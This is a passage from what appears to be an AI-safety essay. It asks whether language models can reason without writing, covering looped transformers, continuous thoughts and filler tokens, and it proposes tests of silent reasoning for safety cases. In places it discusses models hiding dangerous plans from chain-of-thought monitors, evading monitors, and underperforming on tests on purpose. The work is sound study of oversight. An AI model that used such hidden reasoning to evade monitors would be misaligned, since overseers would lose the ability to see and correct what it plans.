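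The gains were uneven on problems stated in words. Mistral 7B, an open model, solved 38% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems when trained on answers alone, 51% after gradual deletion and 68% with written steps. For Phi-3, a smaller model from Microsoft, the figures were 28%, 31% and 74%, so gradual deletion barely helped. The method therefore worked only partly, even on short and simple reasoning, since the written solutions in this set were only about 20 tokens long.

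Developers still have a good reason to improve methods for training models to work through problems without writing out the steps. On nine-digit multiplication, the model trained this way was 11 times as fast as the one that wrote out its steps. That speed adds to the pressure to save money that Korbak and colleagues warned about.

### Chess without search

Chess is closer to planning than multiplication, which a calculator can do. Programs traditionally play chess by searching through possible moves, replies to those moves, and so on, which is the kind of step-by-step work a model would do in a chain of thought.

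In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to play chess without any such search. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish, the strongest chess program, search for a twentieth of a second after every legal move and estimate the chance of winning. This gave 15 billion estimates, which would have taken a single machine more than 24 years to produce. The network, with 16 layers and 270 million parameters, learned to predict the estimates from the position and the move alone.

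It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, getting every move of each solution right. It can't have memorised most of the answers, because only 1.3% of the puzzle positions were in its training data. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the team behind the program Leela Chess Zero, reports that another network that plays without search found a famous manoeuvre in which a king walks up the board over many moves.

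Ruoss and colleagues' network runs once for each legal move, usually about 30 times, and a simple program picks the move with the best score, so choosing a move takes more than one pass. Small networks they trained to name the best move in a single pass solved 65.7% of the puzzles, compared with 83.3% for those that score each move. Much of the difference came from the amount of training data, since a game yields far more scores than best moves. With equal data, the gap in playing strength shrank by about half.

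A single pass can be enough to play chess well. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between programs, the part of Leela Chess Zero that proposes a move in one pass was rated 2292, and their own largest network was rated 2299. Leela Chess Zero was rated 2858 when it used search.

The network's weaknesses show what it lacks without search. It starts afresh at every move, with no record of its earlier plan, so in a completely won position it could drift from one winning plan to another without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues had to let Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them looked certain to win, so the high rating includes a little outside help. Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was only 2299. Part of the gap may come from differences between the two groups of opponents. But strong players who reviewed its games found that most losses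 to programs came from a single tactical mistake, of the kind that search is good at catching.

When Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of small networks while keeping the number of parameters the same, performance levelled off at around 16 layers, and 32 were no better. They couldn't tell whether a larger network would eventually match Stockfish or whether that would take a new design.

### Does a trained skill carry over to new situations?

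These chess networks trained on billions of examples of one game with fixed rules. Someone planning a serious crime has to deal with hidden information and people who may be unpredictable, and can't practise millions of times. So the chess networks may be weak evidence about dangerous planning, unless what they learned also works outside the positions they trained on.

Chess variants can test this. In Fischer random chess, the pieces on the back row start in a random order, so memorised openings help little. A small version of Ruoss and colleagues' network, with 9 million parameters, was rated 2054 in ordinary chess but 1539 in this variant.

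Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested the idea more systematically with a 270-million-parameter network that picks its move in one pass. They removed from its training data every position that can only arise after a pawn has turned into another piece, such as a board with three white queens, and then tested it on those positions. The network fully solved 54.7% of these puzzles, against 58.8% of familiar ones. In ordinary games with the extra pieces, it chose Stockfish's top move about 30% of the time, compared with 56% in familiar positions, though part of that drop may be because those positions offer several good moves. On artificial boards with up to 15 knights, it chose the top move just 2% of the time, but 90% of its moves were still legal.

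So the rules carried over almost completely, while the quality of play fell as the positions became stranger. A language model that learned to plan in a similar way might do well in situations slightly different from its training and choose poorly in very unfamiliar ones. This supports the hope that truly new plans will need written reasoning. It is much less reassuring about plans that combine familiar parts, such as a known way into a computer system and a known way of avoiding notice.

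Language models might also learn to do more in one pass without a Stockfish for real life. Leela Chess Zero learned by playing against itself, without estimates from an outside program. Its search found better moves than the network alone would have chosen, and training on the results made the network stronger. A language model's written reasoning could play the role of the search. A developer could let a model think at length about many kinds of problems, keep the answers that turn out to be right, and train the next model to give them directly. The resulting model would be broader than any chess network, because the problems could come from every field it works in. Deng and colleagues tried a small version of this, and their mixed results on word problems suggest that it would be harder than in chess. It would also work better for programming, where someone can check the answers, than for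 predicting how a particular guard will react, where nobody can.

A model that reasons without writing will probably always be weaker than the same model with a chain of thought, just as Leela Chess Zero is weaker without search than with it. This should not reassure an overseer much, because an unwritten plan only has to be good enough to succeed. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play chess without search is far weaker than Stockfish, yet it beats nearly every human player. It does worse against other programs, which suggests that overseers could defend against unwritten plans by using machines that search to look for mistakes in the model's actions.

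## The case that new architectures will matter first

According to a third group of arguments, readable reasoning will end because developers will change the model's design, even if one pass through an ordinary transformer can never hold a dangerous plan. In the standard transformer, a result that reaches the top layer can get back to the bottom only as a written token. Developers can remove this limit, for example by running the same layers again on their own output before the model produces a token, or by giving the next pass the numbers from the top layer instead of a word.

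Developers have reasons to want models that reason without words, even if they have no wish to hide the reasoning. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, point out that most words in a chain of thought only keep the text fluent, while a few require difficult planning, yet models spend nearly the same computation on each. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in their survey *The Latent Space*, add that turning internal states into words and back takes time and loses detail. They also acknowledge that people can't directly read the long lists of numbers that would replace the words.

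### Running the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers. The first two layers turn the text into an internal representation, the next four form a core that runs repeatedly, and the last two turn the result into a prediction. With $P$, $R$ and $C$ for these three parts, a pass with $r$ loops works like this:

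$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The state $s_0$ is random noise, and each loop refines it. The core receives the processed text $e$ again in every loop, because otherwise the outcome would depend only on $s_0$. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32, so the model would learn to work with different amounts of computation.

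On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the model solved almost none with one loop and 35% to 42% with 32 loops, depending on how strictly the answer's format was graded. That exaggerates the benefit of looping, since a model trained to loop may be useless when it can't. Geiping and colleagues therefore trained a twin that ran the core only once. After training on the same amount of text, the looped model solved about 10% and the twin about 2%. The gap was smaller on science questions that mostly need recall. But the looped model had used far more computation, so the comparison shows what loops add to a small set of weights, not whether they are the best use of computation.

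A later model family, Ouro, loops its whole stack of layers. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained one version with 24 layers and another with 48, each with four loops, so a token passes through 96 or 192 layers. After every loop, a small exit gate estimates the probability that the model should stop there. If the gate gives 0.3 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second, the probability of having stopped by then is 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. This exceeds a threshold of 0.6, so with that setting the software stops after two loops. The larger Ouro model, with 2.6 billion parameters, did as well on several reasoning tests as ordinary models with 8 billion.

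In experiments with small models, Zhu and colleagues found that looping made networks better at using the facts they had stored, but didn't let them store more. Looped and ordinary networks both memorised about two bits per parameter. In one test, networks had to evaluate a nested arithmetic expression, such as $(a \times b) + c$ modulo 23, without writing any intermediate results. On the longest expressions, three layers run four times got 92% right. Twelve different layers, which do the same amount of computation, got 35%, and three layers run once got 11%.

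A model with four loops is still a transformer of fixed depth, so the theorems about fixed depth apply to it. If it ran more loops on longer inputs, it could use the doubling method from Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs without more weights. But looping has not yet replaced written reasoning. The version of Ouro trained for hard mathematics still writes out a long chain of thought, running up to four loops for each token.

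### Passing on numbers instead of a word

Coconut, a method from Hao and colleagues, leaves the model's layers as they are and changes what happens between passes. The software takes the list of numbers at the top, which they call a continuous thought, and feeds it straight back in at the bottom instead of turning it into a token. After a set number of continuous thoughts, the model goes back to writing words. Six continuous thoughts amount to six passes in sequence, each building on the one before, and none of them adds anything to the text.

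The training resembles Deng and colleagues' gradual deletion. The model first learns from written solutions. The trainers then replace the first written step with continuous thoughts, later the first two steps, and so on. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) writes the loss at stage $k$ as

$$\mathcal{L}^{(k)} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p\left(s_{k+1}, \dots, s_M \mid h_k, x\right)\right]$$

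where $x$ is the question, $s_{k+1}, \dots, s_M$ are the steps that remain in writing, and $h_k$ is the hidden state that stands in for the first $k$ steps. Nothing in this formula rewards $h_k$ for resembling the deleted text. It only has to help predict what comes next, so training could settle on representations that don't correspond to any sentence.

Hao and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2. The model solved 16.5% of GSM8K problems when trained to answer directly, 34.1% with six continuous thoughts, and 42.9% with written reasoning. A version given the same staged training, but with meaningless pause tokens in place of the continuous thoughts, solved 24.1%. So about ten points came from feeding results back, rather than from the extra computation that added tokens allow.

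Continuous thoughts scored 97.0% on ProsQA, against 77.5% for written reasoning. ProsQA is a logic puzzle in which the model has to find a route through a network of made-up categories with many dead ends. Hao and colleagues think continuous thoughts did better because a word commits the model to one branch, while a continuous thought can keep several open. In one example, when they made the model switch to words after its first continuous thought, its leading candidate had a probability of 0.33. When it switched after the second, it gave a probability of 0.87 to a concept from a different branch. This is a plausible account of what happens inside the model, but it doesn't explain the score, because the version with pause tokens reached 96.6% and Deng and colleagues' method reached 98.2%. The staged training seems to have mattered more than the continuous thoughts.

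Coconut also needs readable reasoning early in training. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained the model on continuous thoughts from the start, it solved 14.4% of the GSM8K problems, slightly fewer than with no reasoning. Training is slow, too, because the model has to compute the continuous thoughts one after another, while ordinary training processes every position in a text at once.

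In September, *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposed a design that would carry a hidden state from each token to the next, through both the prompt and the answer. The longest chain of computation would grow with every token, as it does in an ordinary chain of thought, but the intermediate results wouldn't have to appear in the text, which could be about something else. Zhang hasn't yet shown that the design improves reasoning or runs efficiently.

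It therefore matters a great deal for step supervision whether a hidden state can pass from one token to the next without going through the text. A model that only loops within each token can do a few hundred layers of unwritten computation between two tokens. If the hidden state carries over, the unwritten computation can continue through the whole answer.

### Combining facts for the first time

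A dangerous plan may combine familiar parts in a new way. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) studied a simple version of the ability to make such combinations and found that looping makes a qualitative difference.

Their example is the question of who is married to the performer of "Imagine". A transformer can identify John Lennon in its lower layers and then Yoko Ono in its upper layers. But training may have stored the fact of their marriage only in the lower layers, which have already run by the time the model identifies Lennon. A looped model can run those layers again.

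To test this, Kohli and colleagues invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts connecting them. The training data included every fact on its own. It also included 273,600 questions that chained two facts, but these used only 95% of the facts. They then tested the models on about 2,000 two-step questions made entirely from the remaining 5%, which the models had learned but never had to combine. Each answer was a single token, so the models couldn't write down the intermediate step.

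A block of four layers run once never learned to answer these questions. The same block run twice learned after about 7,000 passes through the data, and run four times it needed about 2,000. An ordinary network with eight different layers, which does as much computation as four layers run twice, also failed completely, so greater depth alone doesn't explain the improvement. When Kohli and colleagues examined the eight-layer network's internal states, they found that it often identified the entity in the middle but couldn't take the second step. Training hadn't rewarded storing a copy of the facts needed for that step in the upper layers.

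They then tested longer chains in a smaller world of 200 entities. They began training with single facts and two-step questions, and added the next length whenever the model got 95% of new questions right. A model with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 facts. Discovering the general procedure was the hard part. A model trained with a varying number of loops took more than 1.3 million updates to master chains of four facts, then quickly progressed to chains of 19.

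With the usual number of loops, all these models struggled with chains longer than those in training. With extra loops at test time, the eight-loop model could follow chains of 24 facts. This was partly because it had trained on longer chains than the others, so Kohli and colleagues repeated the comparison with every model trained on chains of up to 12 facts. The six-loop model then reached 14 facts and the eight-loop model 19. Models trained with four loops or fewer did not improve with extra loops.

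As loops are added, the model's confidence in the right answer rises to a peak and then declines, and the peak is lower for longer chains. Kohli and colleagues call this overthinking. Supplying the input again at every loop, as Geiping and colleagues do, didn't prevent it.

Someone could make a finished model better at silent reasoning by changing one setting, which is troubling for an overseer. But these networks were tiny and were trained thousands of times on the same unambiguous facts. Models trained on ordinary text have so far gained little from running more loops than they were trained with. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the larger Ouro model, which was trained with four loops. The first row gives the base model's score on a general knowledge test, and the other two give the reasoning version's scores on mathematics competitions, where it writes out its working.

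| Test | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops | 6 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.6 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 69.2 | 39.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.0 | 52.0 | 70.3 | 64.7 | 56.3 | 39.0 |

Better training may prevent some of this decline. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, trained the smaller Ouro model to settle towards a state that further loops don't change. By the eighth loop, its score on GSM8K had fallen 8% from its peak, compared with 20% without this training, and the peak was also higher.

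### What a loop costs and what it is worth

Each loop can start only after the previous one finishes, so four loops in a standard looped model take about four times as long per token as one. The model also has to keep four sets of intermediate results in memory.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LoopCoder-v2*, tested a design that avoids most of the delay by overlapping the loops. While one token is in its second loop, the next token is in its first. This shortcut requires each later loop to start from the previous loop's result for the neighbouring token. They trained programming models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and found that a second loop raised the share of real software problems solved on SWE-bench Verified from 43.0% to 64.4%. With a third loop, it fell to 27.6%. They attribute this to the neighbour's result doing the same damage in every loop, while the benefit of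 another loop shrinks quickly after the second. The shortcut may therefore have caused the drop, but a developer who wanted many loops would have to do without it and accept slower answers.

Memory is easier to save. Zhu and colleagues found that while Ouro writes its answer, it can keep only the results of the last loop without lowering its 78.9% score on GSM8K. This matters for oversight because the first loop at a new token then reads what the fourth loop computed at earlier tokens, so late results can reach early computation without going through the text. Ouro wasn't trained with this arrangement and may not make use of it, but a model that was could carry a hidden line of reasoning from token to token.

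Training looped models is also difficult. Zhu and colleagues started training Ouro with eight loops but cut the number to four after training became unstable. Geiping and colleagues had two failed runs before their final one. In the first, the model ended up with the same internal state for every token. In the second, it learned to ignore the looped state, so 32 loops were no better than one.

Reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason at length, did not significantly improve Ouro at first. Fast text-generation software assumes that every token goes through the same number of layers, but Ouro's exit gate lets that number vary. *Prioritize the Process, Not Just the Outcome* (2026) got further with a kind of step supervision, rewarding the model's internal steps, which people can't read, as well as its answers. Ouro then solved 26.7% of the problems in a 2026 mathematics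 competition, compared with 3.3% for an ordinary model with 4 billion parameters, though Ouro used much more computation per token.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, put a number on the value of looping. They trained 116 small models, all 20 layers deep once the loops are counted, and fitted this formula to their prediction error $L$:

$$L = E + A\,(N_{\text{once}} + r^{\varphi} N_{\text{rec}})^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}$$

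Here $N_{\text{once}}$ is the number of parameters that the model uses once per token, $N_{\text{rec}}$ is the number in the looped block, $r$ is the number of loops, and $D$ is the amount of training text. The other letters are fitted constants. If $\varphi$ were 1, running a block four times would be as good as having four different blocks, and if it were 0, the repetitions would not help at all. The measured value is 0.46, so a block that runs four times is as good as $4^{0.46} \approx 1.9$ different blocks. As a result, a model with 410 million parameters and four loops predicts text about as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

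At that rate, looping is a poor choice for a developer who mainly wants good predictions from a given amount of training computation. But the formula probably understates its value for reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues note that in earlier comparisons at equal computation, looped models did worse than ordinary ones at prediction and factual knowledge but matched or beat them on reasoning tests. Adding several parallel channels between loops raised the exponent to 0.65, while a common way of saving computation during training lowered it to 0.38.

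Developers may be able to add loops to existing models instead of training new ones from scratch. You, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers*, did this with a model of 1.7 billion parameters. Looping on every token made the model less accurate than the original at equal computation. With Ouro's design, a second loop barely changed the prediction for about half of the tokens and made it worse for another fifth. When they trained the model to loop only where it helps, it beat the original's best score on competition mathematics by about 3.4 points for the same computation. These models still wrote up to 32,000 tokens per answer. For now, loops seem to work best as an addition to written reasoning, so overseers still have text to read, but more hidden computation goes into producing it.

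### Whether leading models already do this

As of early December 2026, no leading model is documented to use looping or continuous thoughts. The closest thing to evidence concerns GPT-6 Astra. *The Information* reported on September 1 that OpenAI had built it with a new architecture. A TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) identifies this architecture as "recurrent depth", another name for looping. A week after the report, Raschka was still treating the architecture as a rumour. OpenAI says Astra can do many more tasks without a chain of thought, which fits the report but would also fit an ordinary transformer with better training.

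Hashim quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, as writing that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Whether he is right depends on details that the term "recurrent depth" doesn't specify. Two loops that start afresh at every token would affect oversight about as much as doubling the number of layers. Dozens of loops, or a state that carries over between tokens, would remove most of the reason to expect hard thinking to appear in text.

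### Is reasoning already hidden?

A more radical position is that a new architecture wouldn't make supervising written reasoning much less effective, because models that write out their reasoning already do most of it internally. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, compares three explanations of why writing helps. The words may carry the reasoning, the extra computation may help whatever the words are, or the reasoning may happen in hidden states that the text only partly reflects. Wang considers the third explanation the best default assumption.

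One piece of evidence is that written reasoning often leaves out things that influenced the answer. Researchers can also tell from a model's internal states whether its answer will be correct before it has finished writing the relevant reasoning. And they can make a model reason better without a chain of thought by strengthening a few of its internal features; larger models then reason almost as well as they do with one. Wang grants that many of these experiments don't control for the amount of computation, so they can't fully separate the explanations.

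In one sense the claim is true of every transformer, because all the computation happens in the layers and the text only carries results from one pass to later ones. But a task can require text even if that text records only part of the reasoning, just as someone multiplying large numbers on paper needs to write the partial products but can carry digits in their head. If a researcher can predict the answer halfway through a written solution, the model can do the rest internally, but it may still have needed the half it had already written. Wang accepts that the text can be part of the reasoning on tasks that need explicit intermediate steps, and that monitoring works best on those tasks.

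This reply is enough for Schulz's safety case, which requires the text to be necessary but not complete. It doesn't help if the dangerous part of a long task is one short decision that the model never writes down. It would also be much weaker if developers adopted the new designs, because a task that needs written steps today might then need only loops or continuous thoughts.

Overseers would still have some evidence of the model's reasoning. Ouro can produce a provisional next token after every loop, and when Hao and colleagues translated a continuous thought from a mathematics problem into words, they found intermediate values of the calculation. But they knew which values to look for. Detecting a harmful intention in the same kind of numbers would be much harder, especially if the model had learned representations that don't correspond to any word.

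## How to test a model without its written reasoning

These views persist partly because researchers have no simple way to measure how much a model can work out without writing. Schulz, whose safety case depends on such a measurement, warns that a test overestimates this ability if the model can still write its reasoning somewhere, and underestimates it if something keeps the model from performing as well as it can.

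For a safety case, underestimating a model's silent reasoning is the more dangerous error, because a developer may then rely on written reasoning when the model can already plan silently. Overestimating it may stop a developer from relying on written reasoning when that would be safe. Both errors are a problem when measuring whether silent reasoning is improving, since scores can rise because newer models write more in their answers or because testers get better at prompting them.

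### Reasoning that moves into the answer

Many models let the user switch thinking on or off. When it is off, the model leaves the reasoning section of its output empty and goes straight to its answer. The score in this mode may not reliably measure how well the model can reason without writing out its steps.

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that three Qwen3 models usually still reasoned in writing with their thinking mode off. One of Alibaba's open models, Qwen3-8B, got 63% right on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, with thinking on and wrote an average of 11,394 tokens per problem. With thinking off, it got 24% right and still wrote 4,062 tokens. Every AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, so the answer itself takes up very few of those tokens. In one example, the model worked through numbered steps, wrote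 "Wait", rejected what it had just done, and ended with a wrong number. The prompt had told it to reason step by step. Another model judged the three models' answers on three tests and found written reasoning in at least 92% of those given with thinking off.

The model therefore still wrote a chain of thought when it scored 24%, though in a different place and at about a third of the usual length, so the 24% is not a single-pass score.

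Differences in answer length can distort comparisons between models. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of a base model only on direct answers, and another on a mixture of direct answers and long reasoning. With thinking off, the first copy solved 53% of a set of 500 mathematics problems and the second solved 77%. But the first copy wrote 430 tokens per problem and the second wrote 2,971, so much of the improvement may have come from the extra text rather than from better silent mathematics.

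The label "non-thinking" is no more reliable when it applies to a whole model. Alibaba released Qwen3-4B-Instruct as a non-thinking model, but Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Lock Expert*, found that it wrote 9,932 tokens per AIME problem. It got 63% right, compared with 68% for the original Qwen3-4B with thinking on. Ma, He and colleagues (2025) found that skipping the thinking stage can improve accuracy when tokens are limited. With about 700 tokens per problem, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 got 51% right on one competition set without the thinking stage and 29% with it. This is useful for saving money, but 700 tokens still leave plenty of room for a worked solution.

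To rule this out, a tester has to limit the whole response, not just the thinking stage. Schulz suggests allowing only a small, fixed number of tokens, a single letter, or code without comments. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) tells the model to give only a number and shows it ten solved problems in that format. Where the provider allows it, he also begins the model's response with "Answer:", so the answer should come next.

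With such a limit, the model has no room to write intermediate steps, so the score reflects a few forward passes at most. It reflects exactly one pass only if the answer is a single token, because in a longer answer each token can help the model produce the next, as in Deng and colleagues' multiplications.

A strict limit also rules out testing long series of commands, which an agent can use as a scratchpad. A short-answer test can measure single decisions, such as whether a piece of code contains a flaw or which of four actions a guard is least likely to notice. It doesn't measure what the model could accomplish through a series of such decisions.

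### Why meaningless tokens can help

Limiting the response can also make a test underestimate the model's ability, because it removes both words and positions at which the model could compute. Testers can restore those positions with filler tokens, such as the dots in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

The dots didn't help in that experiment, and other early tests found the same for GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. But Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that transformers can learn to use filler. They trained a four-layer model to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero in every digit position, counting only the last digit of each sum. Take the list 05, 75, 22, 13. For the last three items, the first digits add up to 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and the second digits to 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. Both sums end in 0, so the answer is yes.

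A list of 12 items contains 220 possible triples, which is a lot to check at the few positions the list provides. With dots, the model can add up one pair of items at each dot. In the next layer, it can check at each dot whether a third item brings the sum to zero, and at the final position it can check whether this was true at any dot. It processes all the dots at the same time. On lists of 12 items with three digits each, the model got 100% right with dots. A model trained to answer immediately got 66%, close to guessing.

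To teach the model to use dots, Pfau and colleagues had to mix in written solutions that listed the sum of every pair, so that no step depended on an earlier one. When they trained the model on dots alone, the dots didn't help. Training on solutions in which later steps depended on earlier results almost never taught the model to use dots either.

London and Kanade (2025) proved in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that, with a polynomial amount of filler, constant-depth transformers with constant precision can solve every problem in AC0, some of which they can't solve without filler. In their construction, each filler token stands for one gate in a circuit or one connection between gates. One transformer layer copies the gates' inputs to the positions that stand for connections, and the next layer combines them at the gates, so two transformer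 layers compute one circuit layer. More filler allows more gates in each circuit layer but doesn't add circuit layers.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves a similar result for TC0, using a slightly idealised form of attention. The filler tokens hold every combination a question asks about. For example, checking whether any three of $n$ items add up to zero takes about $n^3$ filler tokens, one for each choice of three. With a polynomial number of filler tokens, a transformer of fixed depth can solve exactly the problems in TC0, so filler alone doesn't take it past the limit that already applies to a single pass without filler.

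Looping does take it further. Let $\mathrm{TC}^d$ be the class of problems that majority circuits of polynomial size can solve when their depth may grow as $(\log n)^d$. Merrill and Sabharwal's result is then

$$\text{polynomial filler} + O(\log^d n)\ \text{loops} \;=\; \mathrm{TC}^d$$

With $d = 0$, the number of loops is fixed and the class of problems the model can solve is TC0. With $d = 1$, the model can solve graph connectivity for graphs of any size. Filler makes the computation wider but not deeper, so giving an ordinary transformer 10,000 dots doesn't add any serial steps. Loops do add serial steps, so a looped model may be able to do more than it does in a test at its usual number of loops, at least if it has learned to use extra ones.

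### Filler in recent models

Recent models can use filler without special training. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 907 fairly easy competition problems, and it got 45% right when it had to answer immediately. When the prompt counted from 1 to 300 after each problem, it got 51%. Repeating the problem five times had the same effect.

The gain came from the filler tokens themselves, not from the longer prompt encouraging the model to try harder. When Greenblatt told the model that filler was coming but left it out, the score stayed at about 46%. When he included the filler numbers but called them distractors, the score was 51% again.

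Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found a much larger effect with DeepSeek V3, an open model. Their problems were small systems of equations, such as "If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" The intermediate values here are 102, 81 and 243, and the answer is 164. Filler raised the model's accuracy from 31% to 61%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, presumably because those positions could not attend to text that came later.

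Brauer and colleagues also converted the model's internal state at each layer and position into the token it most resembled, to see what the model was computing. Without filler, the intermediate numbers appeared one after another in successively higher layers at the answer position. With filler, they appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers, but spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its solution, each number appeared in its internal state just before the model wrote it. Working over filler therefore looks like an ordinary forward pass with more positions to work in, as one would expect from the proofs.

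Extra room for computation may not explain every gain from filler tokens. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) blocked the filler positions from attending to the question in one multiplication test with Qwen3-235B. The gain remained, so it can't have come from the model working on the problem at those positions. The filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention.

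A tester can't rely on one standard kind of filler either:

- On generated arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 Pro got 53% right with a plain prompt and 32% with filler, but 68% when Greenblatt repeated each problem ten times.
- DeepSeek V3 gained nothing measurable from filler on the same arithmetic, although filler nearly doubled its score on systems of equations.
- Baherwani and colleagues tried 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B. The kinds that hurt most when the prompt contained no solved examples helped most when it contained five or ten.
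- In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025), filler raised scores on multiple-choice tests by up to 12 points, but more than 64 copies of one padding token badly hurt all but one of the models.

Filler can also bring back the first error by changing how the model responds. Lists of animals or colours made Qwen3.5-397B drop the short format and write at length, and its multiplication score fell almost to zero. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to gain 30 points on arithmetic from filler, reaching 92%. But its provider doesn't let outsiders start the model's response, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that they may have scored an unrepresentative selection of its answers. The margin of error was about twice as wide as for most other models, although it should be narrower for a score so close to 100%, which suggests that many answers weren't counted.

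Filler may matter outside the laboratory because a model can produce its own. When Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to do so and showed it examples, it complied in 71% of attempts. Its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 46% when it counted to 25 before answering. Pfau and colleagues point out that any text can serve as filler if it takes little computation to write. An agent's ordinary output is full of such text, including polite phrases, repeated instructions and routine code. A test without filler may therefore let the model do less computation than it can in normal use.

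### Training a model to answer silently

Prompts can only bring out abilities that a model already knows how to use. Schulz therefore also proposes training a copy of the model to answer without written reasoning. The tester has the model solve problems in writing, deletes the reasoning, and trains the copy on the remaining questions and answers. If the copy can't learn to do this, Schulz counts that as evidence that the task needs written reasoning.

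A copy's failure to learn is weaker evidence than it looks, because the tester may have chosen the wrong training method. The kind of training Schulz proposes failed for Deng and colleagues on nine-digit multiplication, but gradually deleting the written steps worked. Training with filler dots has the same weakness, since Pfau and colleagues' models had to train on a particular kind of written solution before they could use the dots.

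A model might also do badly on purpose, which is another reason not to rely on prompts alone.

### Memory and guessing

A model that saw a problem during training can recall the answer without reasoning. Recall inflates scores more when the model can't write out its reasoning, because a model that can write it out might have solved the problem anyway.

Greenblatt saw signs of memorization when he tested Claude Opus 4.5 on well-known competition problems, including past AIME papers. It got 80% to 90% right without any written reasoning, and did about as well on hard problems as on easy ones. A model that was working out the answers should do worse as problems get harder. Greenblatt's own set had mostly easy problems, but they came from less familiar sources or were less likely to appear next to their answers. Opus 4.5 got 45% on that set, and its accuracy fell with difficulty. Memorization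 could also have raised Qwen3-8B's score with thinking off, since the 2024 AIME had been public for more than a year when the model was released.

Other checks test directly for memorization. *CresOWLve* (2026), which introduces a set of creative puzzles, shows a model several slightly different versions of a puzzle and asks which is the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 73% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Testers can also reword the questions. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 questions from the general knowledge test MMLU. When the new versions referred to things indirectly, the scores of six models fell by an average of 7 points overall and almost 20 points in law and ethics. Some of that drop may be because the new wording was harder to understand.

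Problems generated at random avoid most of this, because the model can't have seen them. But the easiest problems to generate are arithmetic, which may be a poor guide to a model's ability to plan.

Guessing is harder to remove than it seems, because the shortest answers are also the easiest to guess. A single letter guarantees a single pass, but with four options a model that knows nothing gets 25% right. If a model solves a share $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest with success rate $g$, its score is $s = k + (1-k)g$, so

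$$k = \frac{s - g}{1 - g}$$

$g$ is hard to choose. In a second task, Pfau and colleagues' model had to count pairs of items that add up to zero after undoing a change to the digits. Without filler, it got 78.7% right. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 63%, and using that as $g$ gives an estimate that the model solved 42% of the questions. But models reached 75% very early in training, apparently by picking up patterns in the answers. With $g = 0.75$, the estimate falls to 15%. A tester who bases $g$ only on the number of options or the most common answer can easily mistake such patterns for reasoning.

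### What a sound test needs

A test that deals with both errors would meet these conditions:

1. The questions are new to the model and vary in difficulty, and the tester checks that accuracy falls as they get harder.
2. Each answer is one token long where possible, with many plausible alternatives. The tester reports what a model could score from patterns in the answers alone.
3. The tester limits the entire response, starts it with the answer prompt, and reports how often the model breaks the format. Those questions stay in the total.
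4. The model answers the same questions with a plain prompt, with several kinds and lengths of filler, and with the question repeated. The tester picks the best condition on one half of the questions and reports its score on the other half, so that luck doesn't decide the result. For a looped model, the number of loops varies too.
5. A copy of the model gets training in silent answers by more than one method, including the gradual removal of written steps. If it does better than the original, its score is the one that counts.
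6. The model also answers with its reasoning written out, to show that it can solve the questions at all and how much the writing adds.
7. If the result is for a safety case, the questions come from the dangerous task itself, such as finding a weakness in unfamiliar code or predicting what a monitor would flag.

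## Whether newer models solve more without writing

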